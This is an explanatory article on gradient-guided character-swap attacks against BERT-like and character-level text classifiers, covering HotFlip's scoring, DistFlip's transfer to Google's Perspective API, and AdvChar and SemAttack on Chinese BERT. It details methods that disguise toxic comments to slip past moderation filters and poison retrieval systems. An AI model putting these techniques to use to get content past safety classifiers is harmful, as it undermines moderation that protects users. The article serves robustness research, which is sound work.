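# Gradient-guided character swaps against BERT models, and why they damage fluency

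## BERT, word pieces and attacks on text

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, business or sport for a news item, or allowed or blocked for a chat message. Many classifiers are built on BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, or on one of its descendants. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. In text, the change can be as small as one letter.

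A character swap replaces one character with another, though some papers use the term for exchanging two neighbouring letters. Some attacks choose the swap by computing gradients through the target model. HotFlip, from 2018, is the best-known of these and works on models that take individual characters as input. BERT takes whole words and fragments of words as input, so an attacker has to change letters indirectly. The resulting text usually contains misspellings or stray symbols.

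### From text to a label

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model in two stages. For pre-training, they took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the positions at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to predict the original tokens at those positions from the text on both sides. To fine-tune this general model into a classifier, a developer adds one small layer and adjusts all the parameters on labelled examples, which takes a few hours at most on a single graphics processor. The part of the network that scored which word fits a gap is removed at this stage, so the classifier outputs a label but no measure of whether the text reads naturally.

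Take the sentence "The film was good". A tokenizer, which runs before the network does, cuts it into word pieces, the units of BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. A word piece is either a whole word or a fragment; papers also call it a subtoken. The tokenizer also puts a special classification marker in front of the text. Each piece has an embedding, the vector of numbers by which the model represents it, and in the smaller of the two original models (110 million parameters) that vector is 768 numbers long. BERT adds a second vector for the piece's position and a third that separates the two halves of a sentence pair. The sums then pass through 12 layers in which every position draws on every other, to the left and to the right. After the last layer the classifier keeps only the vector *C* at the position of the classification marker and multiplies it by a weight matrix *W* that has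 one row for each label:

probabilities = softmax(*C* *W*ᵀ)

The product contains one score per label. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the model predicts the label with the highest number.

The tokenization step that matters most for character attacks is splitting words into pieces. The tokenizer keeps a word whole if it is in the vocabulary and otherwise builds it from shorter entries. In *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give the example of "boston", which stays whole until changing the *t* to an *f* makes it "bosfon", which splits into *bo*, *##sf* and *##on*. The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. All 26 letters exist as continuation pieces, so the tokenizer can always spell out a misspelling letter by letter. By Liu and colleagues' count,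 the vocabulary holds 438 of the 676 possible two-letter continuations but only 1,438 of the 17,576 possible three-letter ones, so unfamiliar strings tend to split into short pieces.

A reader recognizes "bosfon" as Boston with a typo, but the network's input now has the embeddings of three fragments in place of the embedding for Boston, and every later word has moved two positions along. The rest of the sentence may still be enough to keep the label right, so an attacker looks for words whose misspelling changes the label.

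The splitting also removes the character-level gradients that HotFlip relies on, because the letters inside an English word have no embeddings of their own in BERT. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call a white-box attack that directly modifies single characters impossible, and their own method works through word pieces instead.

BERT is old by the standards of the field, but Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, call encoders like it (models that turn text into vectors and do not write any) essential for work that involves no generation, such as retrieving documents, filtering training data for quality, and scoring outputs in reinforcement learning. The main reason is that they take little compute to run on large volumes of text. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which compares matched encoders and text-generating models, finds that encoders are also better at classification and retrieval at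 a billion parameters or fewer.

That advantage depends on the task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, tested both kinds of model on Chinese hate speech disguised with words that sound the same. Fine-tuned BERT reached an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 82.3, compared with 74.1 for prompted GPT-4o. BERT did worse at spotting false statements, getting 65.2% right, compared with 89.3% for a method that uses a large model's internal states. The comparison left out fine-tuned large models, and GPT-4o has since had several successors, so the margin on hate speech may well be smaller today.

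Roblox, the games platform, uses a classifier descended from BERT to screen chat from users who alter spellings to evade detection. Its chat service carries an average of 6.1 billion messages a day, and since late 2024 the model has checked them for attempts to share or obtain personal information. Roblox (2025) fine-tuned the model from XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual descendant of BERT, and reports a peak load of over 200,000 queries a second. The company gives the example of "5tärtālk" for StarTalk, an invented name that stands in for real social platforms. Users devise such spellings without access to gradients. According to Roblox's model card, the second version of the model splits text with SentencePiece instead of BERT's WordPiece, so the same misspelling can be split in different places.

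### What an attacker works with

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If "positive" scores 2 and "negative" scores 0, softmax gives "positive" a probability of 0.88, and the loss for a positive review is 0.13. Swapping the scores lowers the probability to 0.12 and raises the loss to 2.13. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the text to raise it.

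Attackers often prefer a different formula, the margin loss, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write in this form:

max(score of the correct label − highest score of any other label + κ, 0)

The attacker tries to minimize the margin loss, which reaches zero once some wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by at least κ. Liu and colleagues set κ to 7 for whole sentences, so a review that scores 2 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one starts with a loss of 9, and the search aims for a wrong label that leads by 7 points.

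The gradient lists the slopes of the loss, which are how fast the loss would rise if each number in the input increased slightly. An attacker can use this directly on an image, since a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Attacks on text therefore usually represent the chosen symbol as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at that symbol's position and 0 everywhere else. For BERT this vector is about 30,000 numbers long, and multiplying it by the table of embeddings picks out the row for one word piece. The loss then has a slope for every alternative piece as well, so the attacker can rank the alternatives. However, only vectors with a single 1 correspond to real text, so the attacker has to replace a whole piece, while a slope describes the effect of a tiny change. The ranking is therefore an estimate that still has to be tested on the model.

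An attack that computes gradients needs the model's parameters, which makes it a white-box attack. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs and proceeds by trial and error, and Liu and colleagues say this usually takes hundreds of queries. An outsider is unlikely to have white-box access to a company's private filter, but developers publish many of these models. Roblox released its own classifier as open source in 2025, so anyone can download it and compute gradients through it.

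Researchers report an attack's outcome in two ways. Adversarial accuracy is the model's accuracy on the attacked inputs, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 reviews right and an attack turns 90 of those into errors. The adversarial accuracy is then 5% and the success rate is 90 out of 95, or about 95%.

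### One word changed three ways

Neither figure describes the altered text itself, which can be judged on three properties. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is. Meaning preservation is whether a reader still gives the altered text the label of the original. Detectability is how reliably a person or a program can tell that someone has altered the text. The review "The film was good", with the label "positive", can illustrate how these properties differ.

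| Changed sentence | Edit distance | Fluency | Meaning | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The film was goud | 1 | Poor: "goud" is not an English word | Same; a reader takes it for a typo | High: a spell-checker flags it |
| The film was bad | 3 | Good | Reversed | Low for anyone without the original |
| The film was terrific | 8 | Good | Nearly the same, a little stronger | Low for anyone without the original |

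Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. By this measure, "goud" is closest to the original, "terrific" is furthest away, and the change that reverses the meaning is in between. Edit distance measures how much typing a change took, which is a poor guide to how much the sentence changed for a reader. Counting whole words instead of characters doesn't help, since Guo and colleagues point out that inserting the word "not" can negate a sentence at a distance of 1.

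The change to "bad" also shows why a success rate can mislead. If the classifier now predicts "negative", the prediction is correct and the sentence isn't an adversarial example. A script that compares the new prediction with the old label will still count it as a success. Someone has to check whether the original label applies to the changed sentence, either by asking people or by using an automatic substitute for their judgment.

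Sentence similarity is the common stand-in for similarity of meaning. It is the cosine between two sentence embeddings, usually from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. This is a rough measure of meaning, because "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences, so swapping them can reverse the meaning while the similarity stays high. A misspelling can also lower the similarity without changing the meaning.

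For fluency the usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a language model finds a text; higher means less expected. The language model gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it, and for a text of *n* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. "Goud" is a very unlikely continuation of "The film was", so it raises perplexity, while "bad" barely changes it. Rare names and slang also raise perplexity, even in text that hasn't been attacked.

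An attack can do well on one of these properties and badly on another because each compares the text with something different. Fluency is how well the text fits normal usage of the language, regardless of the original sentence. Meaning preservation depends on whether a reader would understand the altered text the same way as the original, and readers can understand text with many misspellings. Detectability depends on who is looking and with what tools. A typo in a chat message is easy to see but may not raise suspicion, because typos are common in chat.

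A character swap usually keeps the meaning, because readers can easily restore the word, but it usually reduces fluency, because most strings one letter away from a word are not words. In one case, Liu and colleagues changed two words in a report on gloomy money managers, including "economy", which became "econ0my". The classifier then moved the story from business to science and technology, which no reader would do. But the people who judged their altered texts could pick out most of the changed words and correct most of them.

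Word-level attacks replace whole words or tokens, usually with synonyms or with words that a language model proposes. The result consists of real words, so the risk tends to be a changed meaning rather than misspelling. However, in 2021 Guo and colleagues still considered both kinds of attack fairly easy to detect, because word replacements introduce grammatical errors and letter replacements introduce misspellings.

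That would be true even of random character swaps. Gradient-guided swaps come from a search, which could in principle favor edits that read well. Why do they still damage fluency so badly? What does this mean for an attacker who needs the text to get past a spell-checker or a moderator, and for a researcher who uses such texts to measure a classifier's robustness?

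## How a gradient picks a character to replace

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017; usually dated in later work to 2018, when it was published at a conference) describes an attack designed for classifiers that read text one character at a time. In these models, each character has its own position and one-hot vector in the input, so swapping a letter changes the numbers the network receives in a specific way. In one example, a classifier labelled a news report on the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a township in South Africa, as world news with 57% confidence. After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labelled the report as science and technology with 95% confidence.

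HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible character swap from one forward pass, which gives the prediction, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient. Testing each swap directly would take 19,000 runs of the classifier for a 200-character text with a 96-symbol alphabet, and most attacks need several swaps in a row.

### The score for one swap

Suppose a position in the text holds the character *a*, and the attacker is considering replacing it with *b*. The swap would change the position's one-hot vector by adding a vector *v*, which has −1 in the entry for *a*, 1 in the entry for *b* and zeros elsewhere. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this change a flip.

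HotFlip takes the gradient of the loss *J* and assumes that its slopes stay the same all the way from the old character to the new one. This is a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as if it were its tangent line:

change in *J* ≈ ∇*J* · *v*

Only two entries of *v* aren't zero, so the product reduces to a difference between two slopes. With *x*(*a*) and *x*(*b*) for the entries of the two characters:

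score(*a* → *b*) = ∂*J*/∂*x*(*b*) − ∂*J*/∂*x*(*a*)

The first term estimates how adding *b* changes the loss, and the second corrects for removing *a*. The second term is the same for every candidate at a given position, so it doesn't affect which letter is chosen there, but it does matter when the attacker compares positions.

Here is the calculation for the last letter of "mood", with four candidates and invented numbers.

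| New letter | Slope for the new letter | Slope for "d" | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | moop |
| n | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | moon |
| k | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | mook |
| x | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | moox |

"Moop" has the highest score, an estimated rise in the loss of 0.7. If the classifier initially gives the correct label a probability of 57%, its loss is 0.56, and a rise of 0.7 would lower the probability to 28%, low enough for another label to overtake it. "Moox" has a negative score, so it should raise the probability of the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted only strings outside the vocabulary in their experiments, so "moon" would have been excluded whatever its score. The attack makes the same comparison at every position and chooses the swap with the highest score in the whole text.

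### The same score in terms of embeddings

An attacker can also compute the score from embeddings. Software normally finds an embedding by looking up a row of the table, and a lookup has no gradient. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that multiplying the table by the one-hot vector instead gives the step a gradient.

Write *e*(*a*) and *e*(*b*) for the two embeddings, and *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. By the chain rule, the slope for *b* is the product *e*(*b*) · *g*, and likewise for *a*. The score becomes

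score(*a* → *b*) = (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)) · *g*

The two versions agree in the toy example. Suppose the embeddings, again invented, are (0.4, 0.2) for "d" and (0.6, −0.3) for "p", and *g* = (1, −1). The slopes are then 0.2 and 0.9, as in the table, and differ by 0.7. The difference between the embeddings is (0.2, −0.5), and its dot product with *g* is also 0.7.

In the embedding version, the vector *g* points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, and a swap scores well if it moves the embedding a long way in that direction. But the slope is measured at *e*(*a*), so the estimate is likely to be less accurate the further away *e*(*b*) is. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested a version for words that allows only the ten nearest neighbours of the original, partly because the approximation is more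 likely to hold over short distances.

Scoring the whole alphabet takes one dot product per symbol. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that even scoring a whole-word vocabulary this way takes less computation than a single forward pass in every model they considered.

The formula works for any symbol that has an embedding. Wallace and colleagues used it on characters in a film-review classifier built on ELMo, a language model that reads words letter by letter. They put one made-up four-character word in front of every review and used the gradient to choose its characters. The string "u^{b" cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. Others apply the formula to whole tokens, sometimes for purposes other than attacking a classifier. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation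 through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose replacement tokens in a model's output, so that a student model trained on that output learns less.

### Insertions, deletions and longer searches

HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each insertion or deletion as a series of swaps. Inserting an "r" into "talk" to get "tarlk" changes the third position from "l" to "r", the fourth from "k" to "l", and the fifth from padding to "k". The insertion's score is the sum of the scores of these three swaps. A deletion shifts the characters the other way, so dropping the "o" from "actor" changes the fourth position from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to padding.

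A chain of swaps can score higher than a single swap just because it adds up more terms. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide each score by the length of its change vector, which is √(2*N*) for *N* swaps, since every swap contributes a −1 and a 1. Suppose the three swaps behind "tarlk" add up to 1.0. Before the division, that is higher than the 0.7 for "moop". Afterwards it is lower, at 1.0/√6 = 0.41 against 0.7/√2 = 0.49. The correction may make little difference in practice. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) extends the attack to translation systems that read characters, and reports that normalising had little impact.

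One edit is often not enough, and every edit changes the gradient, so the attack has to recompute it after each step. A greedy search makes the single best edit at each step. A beam search keeps the *b* best versions of the text, so it depends less on a first edit that looks good but leaves no good edits to follow. HotFlip ranks a sequence of edits by the sum of their estimated scores, each computed on the text as it stood at that step. The translation study improved on this by using the true loss of the text so far, which is already known from the forward pass, and estimating only the effect of the next edit.

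The gradient-guided search takes on the order of *br* forward passes and as many backward passes to make *r* edits with a beam of width *b*. Measuring the exact loss of every possible edit takes on the order of *brL*|*V*| forward passes, where *L* is the length of the text and |*V*| is the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character text, a 96-symbol alphabet, a beam of width 10 and 20 edits, the gradient-guided search takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, compared with 3.8 million forward passes for the exact method.

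### The test on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a collection of news items in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, which runs filters over the characters of each word to build a vector for it, then feeds the word vectors in order to a recurrent network. The model was trained on 120,000 articles and misclassified 8.27% of the 7,600 test articles without any attack.

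The attack used a beam of 10 and could change at most 10% of the characters in an article. The researchers ran it on a tenth of the test set and varied how confident the classifier had to be in its wrong answer for the attack to count as a success. Even at a required confidence of 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. The greedy search did worse, particularly at producing confident errors. In a separate run on the full test set, with swaps only and no confidence requirement, the success rate was 98.16%.

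At a required confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. An attacker should therefore usually expect to make more edits than the single swap that produced "mooP". About 80% of the edits were swaps, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

To investigate why a single letter has so much effect, Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at the vectors that the network builds for altered words and listed the ordinary words with the most similar vectors.

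| Original | After one edit | Nearest words in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

A reader who sees "loral news" thinks of "local". The network builds a word's vector from its letter sequence, and "loral" matches both "local" and "moral" in four of five positions. Its vector ends up closer to "moral", so the recurrent network has to work with something like "moral news". A character model computes a vector for any string, whereas a model that reads whole words would replace every unknown string with the same unknown-word symbol. Ebrahimi and colleagues think this packs the space of vectors more densely and so makes small changes more dangerous. The table can't show how often a changed word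 ends up closer to a different word, because they picked cases in which the original word was not among the five nearest.

### How much the gradient contributes

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose swaps, with an attacker who tries random swaps and sees only the classifier's output. HotFlip had a clearly higher success rate on AG News, so the classifier's sensitivity to random typos doesn't fully explain the attack's success.

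Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured the difference on another task in *White-to-Black*. They built a toxic-comment classifier that also reads characters, and counted how many swaps each method needed before a toxic comment passed as harmless. About 15% of the comments consist mostly of repeated profanities, which take many swaps to disguise, so they also gave the average for the other 85%.

| Method | Swaps, all comments | Swaps, without the hardest 15% |
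| --- | --- | --- |
| Random position and character | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, beam of 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip with exact checks | 3.2 | 1.66 |

On ordinary comments, the gradient reduced the number of swaps by a factor of about 11. Widening the beam from 1 to 10 made almost no further difference on these comments, but it helped on the ones full of profanities. In the last row, the attack uses the gradient only to discard weak candidates, then runs the classifier on the rest. Gil and colleagues added this step because the gradient's estimate can be wrong. The attack then needed about one fewer swap per comment than with the beam of 10, but it was nearly three times slower.

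The gradient helps less when the attacker will accept almost any damage. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word of a sentence once and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score for agreement with a reference translation. On French text, gradient-chosen swaps lowered the score to 4.27 and random swaps lowered it to 6.98, and both translations were useless. Clean text scored about 37 with a somewhat stronger decoding method. The gap was even smaller for deletions, where the attacker has no new character to choose. The gradient helped much more when the goal was to remove one particular word from the translation. In French, the gradient-guided attack needed 1.9 character changes on average, compared with 7.7 for the random one. The two took about equally long to run, because the backward passes and the sorting of slopes took up the time saved by making fewer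 queries.

In the same study, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the best-scoring swap in every word of each sentence in a German test set, then compared the total estimated rise in loss with the total actual rise. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.61. The estimates also varied less than the true changes. The researchers concluded that the gradient is good enough for ranking edits. That may be a little generous, since both totals grow with sentence length, which could account for some of the correlation.

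In recent tests on language models with large token vocabularies, the signal was noisier. Cardoso and colleagues used the score in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature. They then checked which of the candidates shortlisted by the gradient actually improved the prompt. Candidates near the top of the shortlist were barely more likely to be improvements than those near the bottom, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. The gradient also ranked some helpful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports more accurate rankings for search systems, where the gradient also ranked most of the best replacements highly. The paper instead criticises HotFlip's search procedure, because versions that pick a position at random can return to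 one where they have already failed and test the same candidates again.

Current implementations tend to use the gradient to shortlist replacements, which they then test on the model. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) generated passages that a search system ranks highly for unrelated queries. At each step, their program picks a random token, takes the 100 replacements with the best gradient scores and tests them all on the model. The method they reproduced took about four hours per 50-token passage, mostly because it computed a separate gradient for each query. They reduced this to 15 minutes by averaging the queries into one vector and processing in batches.

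Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used a shortlist of 50 candidates on four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. For every token the attack replaced, they made a control text with a random token in the same position, so the choice of position could not explain a difference. The guided replacements disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six models. But the attack tested up to 50 candidates for each position, while the control used a single random draw, so some of the difference comes from the testing rather than the gradient.

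These results support HotFlip's central claim for the models it was designed for. The gradient estimate is rough, but it is far better than guessing when choosing among about a hundred characters, and a few exact checks can correct many of its mistakes.

### A copy of HotFlip that needs no gradient

HotFlip is a white-box attack, so it can't run directly on a classifier whose parameters are secret. Gil and colleagues therefore trained a second network, DistFlip, to imitate HotFlip. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments against their own classifier, swapping characters until the probability of "toxic" fell below 0.15, and recorded every step. Each step became a training example containing the text before the swap, the position of the swap, and the new character. From these examples, DistFlip learned to predict the next position and character directly from a comment's text.

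DistFlip takes 12 milliseconds per swap. Its best version needed 5.05 swaps per comment, slightly more than HotFlip, but completed an attack 19 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 5 and 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 10. It also works as a black-box attack, assuming that text that misleads one classifier will often mislead another.

Gil and colleagues tested this on Google's Perspective API, an online service that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer flagged them, which took five swaps on average, and then submitted them to Google. The average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic". That figure includes comments rated "uncertain" (scores between 0.3 and 0.7), so it overstates how many would have passed a filter that holds doubtful cases for review.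 In one example, changing "This article sucks" to "This article xuxks" lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.22. In a separate check, human annotators judged 87.6% of altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

### No slot for a letter in BERT

This method requires the network to have an embedding for each character, as some models still do. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, study current language models that take in text as bytes, and an unaccented English letter is one byte. An attacker could compute HotFlip's score for such a model just as for the CharCNN-LSTM.

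In English BERT, the gradient's slopes at the position of a common word such as "mood" correspond to whole word pieces, not to single letters such as the "d". Li and colleagues' attack on search systems uses slopes of this kind on models of BERT's size and replaces tokens without regard to their spelling.

The attacker also can't look up a score for "moop", because it isn't in the vocabulary. When the tokenizer splits it, the text has more positions than before, but HotFlip's formula needs an old and a new embedding at the same position. Michel and colleagues noted in 2019 that edits that change how a word splits would make the method harder to use on models with subword vocabularies, and they left the problem to later work.

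## Character swaps in Chinese BERT

In Chinese BERT, each Chinese character is a token with its own embedding, whereas English BERT has no separate input for each letter of a word. An attacker can therefore use the gradient of the loss to compute HotFlip's score for every possible replacement at every position, just as for a model that reads English letters. Swapping one character for another also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so later tokens keep their positions.

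The main difference is that there are thousands of candidate characters instead of 26 letters. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, argue that this makes HotFlip too slow for Chinese. That is probably overstated, since Wallace and colleagues could score a whole vocabulary of words with little computation. Two of the paper's four authors later helped run a version of HotFlip on Chinese BERT.

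The size of the character set matters more for the output text. Most Chinese characters, unlike English letters, have meanings of their own, and many words consist of two or more characters. A single swap can turn one word into another or leave part of a word next to a character that doesn't belong. With thousands of candidates, the search is also more likely to find a character that strongly suggests a wrong label.

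### How AdvChar searches

Wang, Pan and colleagues call their attack AdvChar, a name that Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChar*, also gave to an unrelated black-box attack. HotFlip scores the replacements directly. AdvChar instead shifts the embeddings by small amounts and then looks for characters that match the result. It repeats four steps up to 100 times:

1. Add the current perturbation *e\**, which starts at zero, to the embeddings of the text.
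2. At each position, find the character whose embedding is nearest to the shifted one. These characters form the new text *x′*.
3. Compute the loss for *x′*.
4. Use the gradient to adjust *e\** so that the loss falls.

The second step leaves most characters unchanged. If the original character's embedding is at 0 on a line and its nearest neighbor's is at 1, a shift of 0.4 changes nothing, because the original is still the nearest character, but a shift of 0.6 produces a swap. Small perturbations therefore produce few swaps.

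The loss has two parts:

loss = ‖*e\**‖ + *c* · *g*(*x′*)

The first part of the loss is the size of the perturbation. The second is the attack objective *g*, which is low when the classifier gets the text wrong, multiplied by a constant *c*. A larger *c* gives more weight to fooling the classifier and less to keeping the perturbation small. Suppose a shift of length 1.2 would replace one character and lower *g* from 2 to −1. With *c* = 5, the swap would lower the loss from 10 to −3.8, so it is worthwhile. With *c* = 0.1, it would raise the loss from 0.2 to 1.1, so it would be better to leave the text unchanged.

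An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and its objective is

*g* = max(score of the correct label − highest score of any other label, −κ)

This is the margin loss from earlier, lowered by κ, which makes no difference to the gradient. As before, a higher κ asks for a more confident error. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance:

*g* = max(highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −κ)

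This is harder, because it isn't enough to push the text out of its class.

The paper doesn't explain how the gradient passes through the step that chooses the nearest character. The objective depends on the new characters, but a tiny shift in the perturbation usually doesn't change which character is nearest, so an ordinary derivative through that step would be zero almost everywhere. A working program has to work around this, for example by taking the gradient at the new character's embedding and applying it to the perturbation.

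### One or two characters are enough

Wang, Pan and colleagues attacked two BERT classifiers. One sorted news titles from the THUCTC collection into 14 topics, after training on 585,390 titles. The other sorted descriptions of financial accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, into 11 types. These descriptions average 94 characters. The table shows the results with *c* and κ both set to 5, alongside those of a random attack that replaces two characters in a title or three in a description.

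| | News titles | WeChat descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before the attack | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Untargeted success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Characters changed, untargeted | 1.58 | 2.57 |
| Targeted success rate | 94.1% | 100% |
| Characters changed, targeted | 2.92 | 6.36 |
| Success rate of random replacement | 4.0% | 0.6% |

The untargeted attack lowers the accuracy of both classifiers to zero and changes less than 3% of the characters in an average WeChat description. Random replacement almost never works, even though it picks the new character from a different cluster of embeddings, so the classifiers are not fragile to just any change. The comparison somewhat overstates the gradient's advantage, because the random attack seems to get one draw per text, while AdvChar can revise the replacement up to 100 times.

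The results of the targeted attack depend on the target label. Wang, Pan and colleagues used "entertainment news" for the titles because it gave the highest success rate in their trials. When they instead used the next label in the numbering, with *c* and κ at 10, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 90.3% and the number of changed characters rose from 3.0 to 4.5.

A higher κ mostly adds edits. Raising it from 5 to 10, with *c* at 10, increased the number of characters changed in the targeted attack on WeChat from 6.4 to 12.6, while the success rate stayed at 99.9%. The main experiments measure the perturbation's size with the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute values, tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer places. With *c* and κ both at 10, switching to ℓ1 reduced the changes in the untargeted attack on titles from 1.72 to 1.58 characters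 but lowered the success rate from 100% to 98.3%.

A second BERT classifier with different parameters often misclassifies the altered texts too. Untargeted texts lowered the accuracy of such classifiers to 56.9% on titles and 55.2% on WeChat, while targeted texts lowered it to 49.1% and 14.3%. The targeted texts contain more changed characters, which may explain part of the larger drops in accuracy.

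### The owner named Yu

One of the news titles reports that police have detained five youths for robbing a supermarket and killing its female owner. AdvChar replaces one of the title's 16 characters, 女 ("female"), with 庾, a surname pronounced Yu, so 女老板 ("the female owner") becomes 庾老板 ("the owner Yu"). The classifier then changes the title's label from society news to entertainment news.

The new phrase contains no misspelling, since 庾 is a valid character and putting a surname before 老板 is a normal way to refer to a shop owner. But the story has no one called Yu. The swap also removes the fact that the victim was a woman, which a reader can't recover from the rest of the title. The story is still plainly about a robbery and a killing, so the correct topic hasn't changed.

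Step 2 was supposed to prevent this kind of result, because Wang, Pan and colleagues describe the nearest character as the closest in meaning. But "female" and a surname have little in common, so a short distance between two embeddings evidently doesn't guarantee a similar meaning.

They attribute the classifier's mistake to 庾 being part of a celebrity's name and appearing only in entertainment news in the training set. From a few cases, they conjecture that Chinese BERT classifiers generally rely on characters typical of a class, without understanding the sentence. They didn't, for example, retrain the classifier without the titles that mention the celebrity and check whether the attack still worked.

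The other published examples give it mixed support. In a sports title, the attack replaces the character for "to" in the score "15 to 7", leaving a run of digits, and the classifier predicts lottery news. That fits the conjecture well. Five more swaps from Wang, Pan and colleagues are harder to summarise:

| Original | After the swap | How it reads | Predicted topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 边框 (border) | 边躯 | "Edge" and "body"; not a word | Education → society |
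| 教授 (professor) | 美授 | "America" and "confer"; not a word | Society → stocks |
| 教师 (teacher) | 蔚师 | At best, a teacher called Wei | Society → education |
| 快乐 (happy) | 末乐 | "End" and half of "happy"; not a word | Entertainment → technology |
| 债市 (bond market) | 港市 | Hong Kong market | Finance → stocks |

The teacher example doesn't fit the conjecture well. The attack removes 教, the first character of the Chinese word for education, yet the classifier moves the title *into* education news. Perhaps 蔚 is common in education titles, but the paper doesn't report this. The last example has a different problem. Its title still begins by mentioning bonds, but it is about the Hong Kong market and could reasonably count as stock news.

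The paper's English translations also make some of the swaps look smoother than they are. For example, the paper translates 美授 as "an American professor", although 授 alone doesn't mean professor. In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) similarly complain that the attack in general tends to produce "out-of-context partial substitutions that impact fluency". "Partial" refers to changing one character of a longer word, as in three or four rows of the table. The term doesn't quite describe 庾老板, which is a well-formed phrase.

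Mistakes like these don't necessarily stop people from understanding the text. In a small test on WeChat descriptions, volunteers chose the correct label for altered texts almost as often as for unaltered ones.

### Restricting the candidates

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) keeps AdvChar's optimisation but changes the second step, choosing the nearest character only from a short list prepared for the original one. It builds these lists in three ways. One collects characters that look similar or have the same pronunciation, and another takes synonyms from Chinese WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning.

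The third method uses BERT itself. For each of 5,178 tokens, the researchers ran up to 100 Wikipedia sentences through the model and stored the token's vector from each sentence. To find candidates for a character, they looked up the 700 stored vectors nearest to its own and kept the tokens that occurred more than five times among them. The candidates depend on the sentence because the vectors do. For 美 in a title about US visas, they include the characters for Britain, Europe and Japan. In a title about a poignant love story, where 美 means "beautiful", they include characters meaning "lonely" and "sad".

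On news titles, the lists had the following effect:

| Source of candidates | Average number per character | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar look or sound | 8.5 | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| Chinese WordNet | 0.3 | 15.6% | 3.6% |
| BERT neighbours | 17.1 | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| All three | At most 25.9 | 99.0% | 92.1% |

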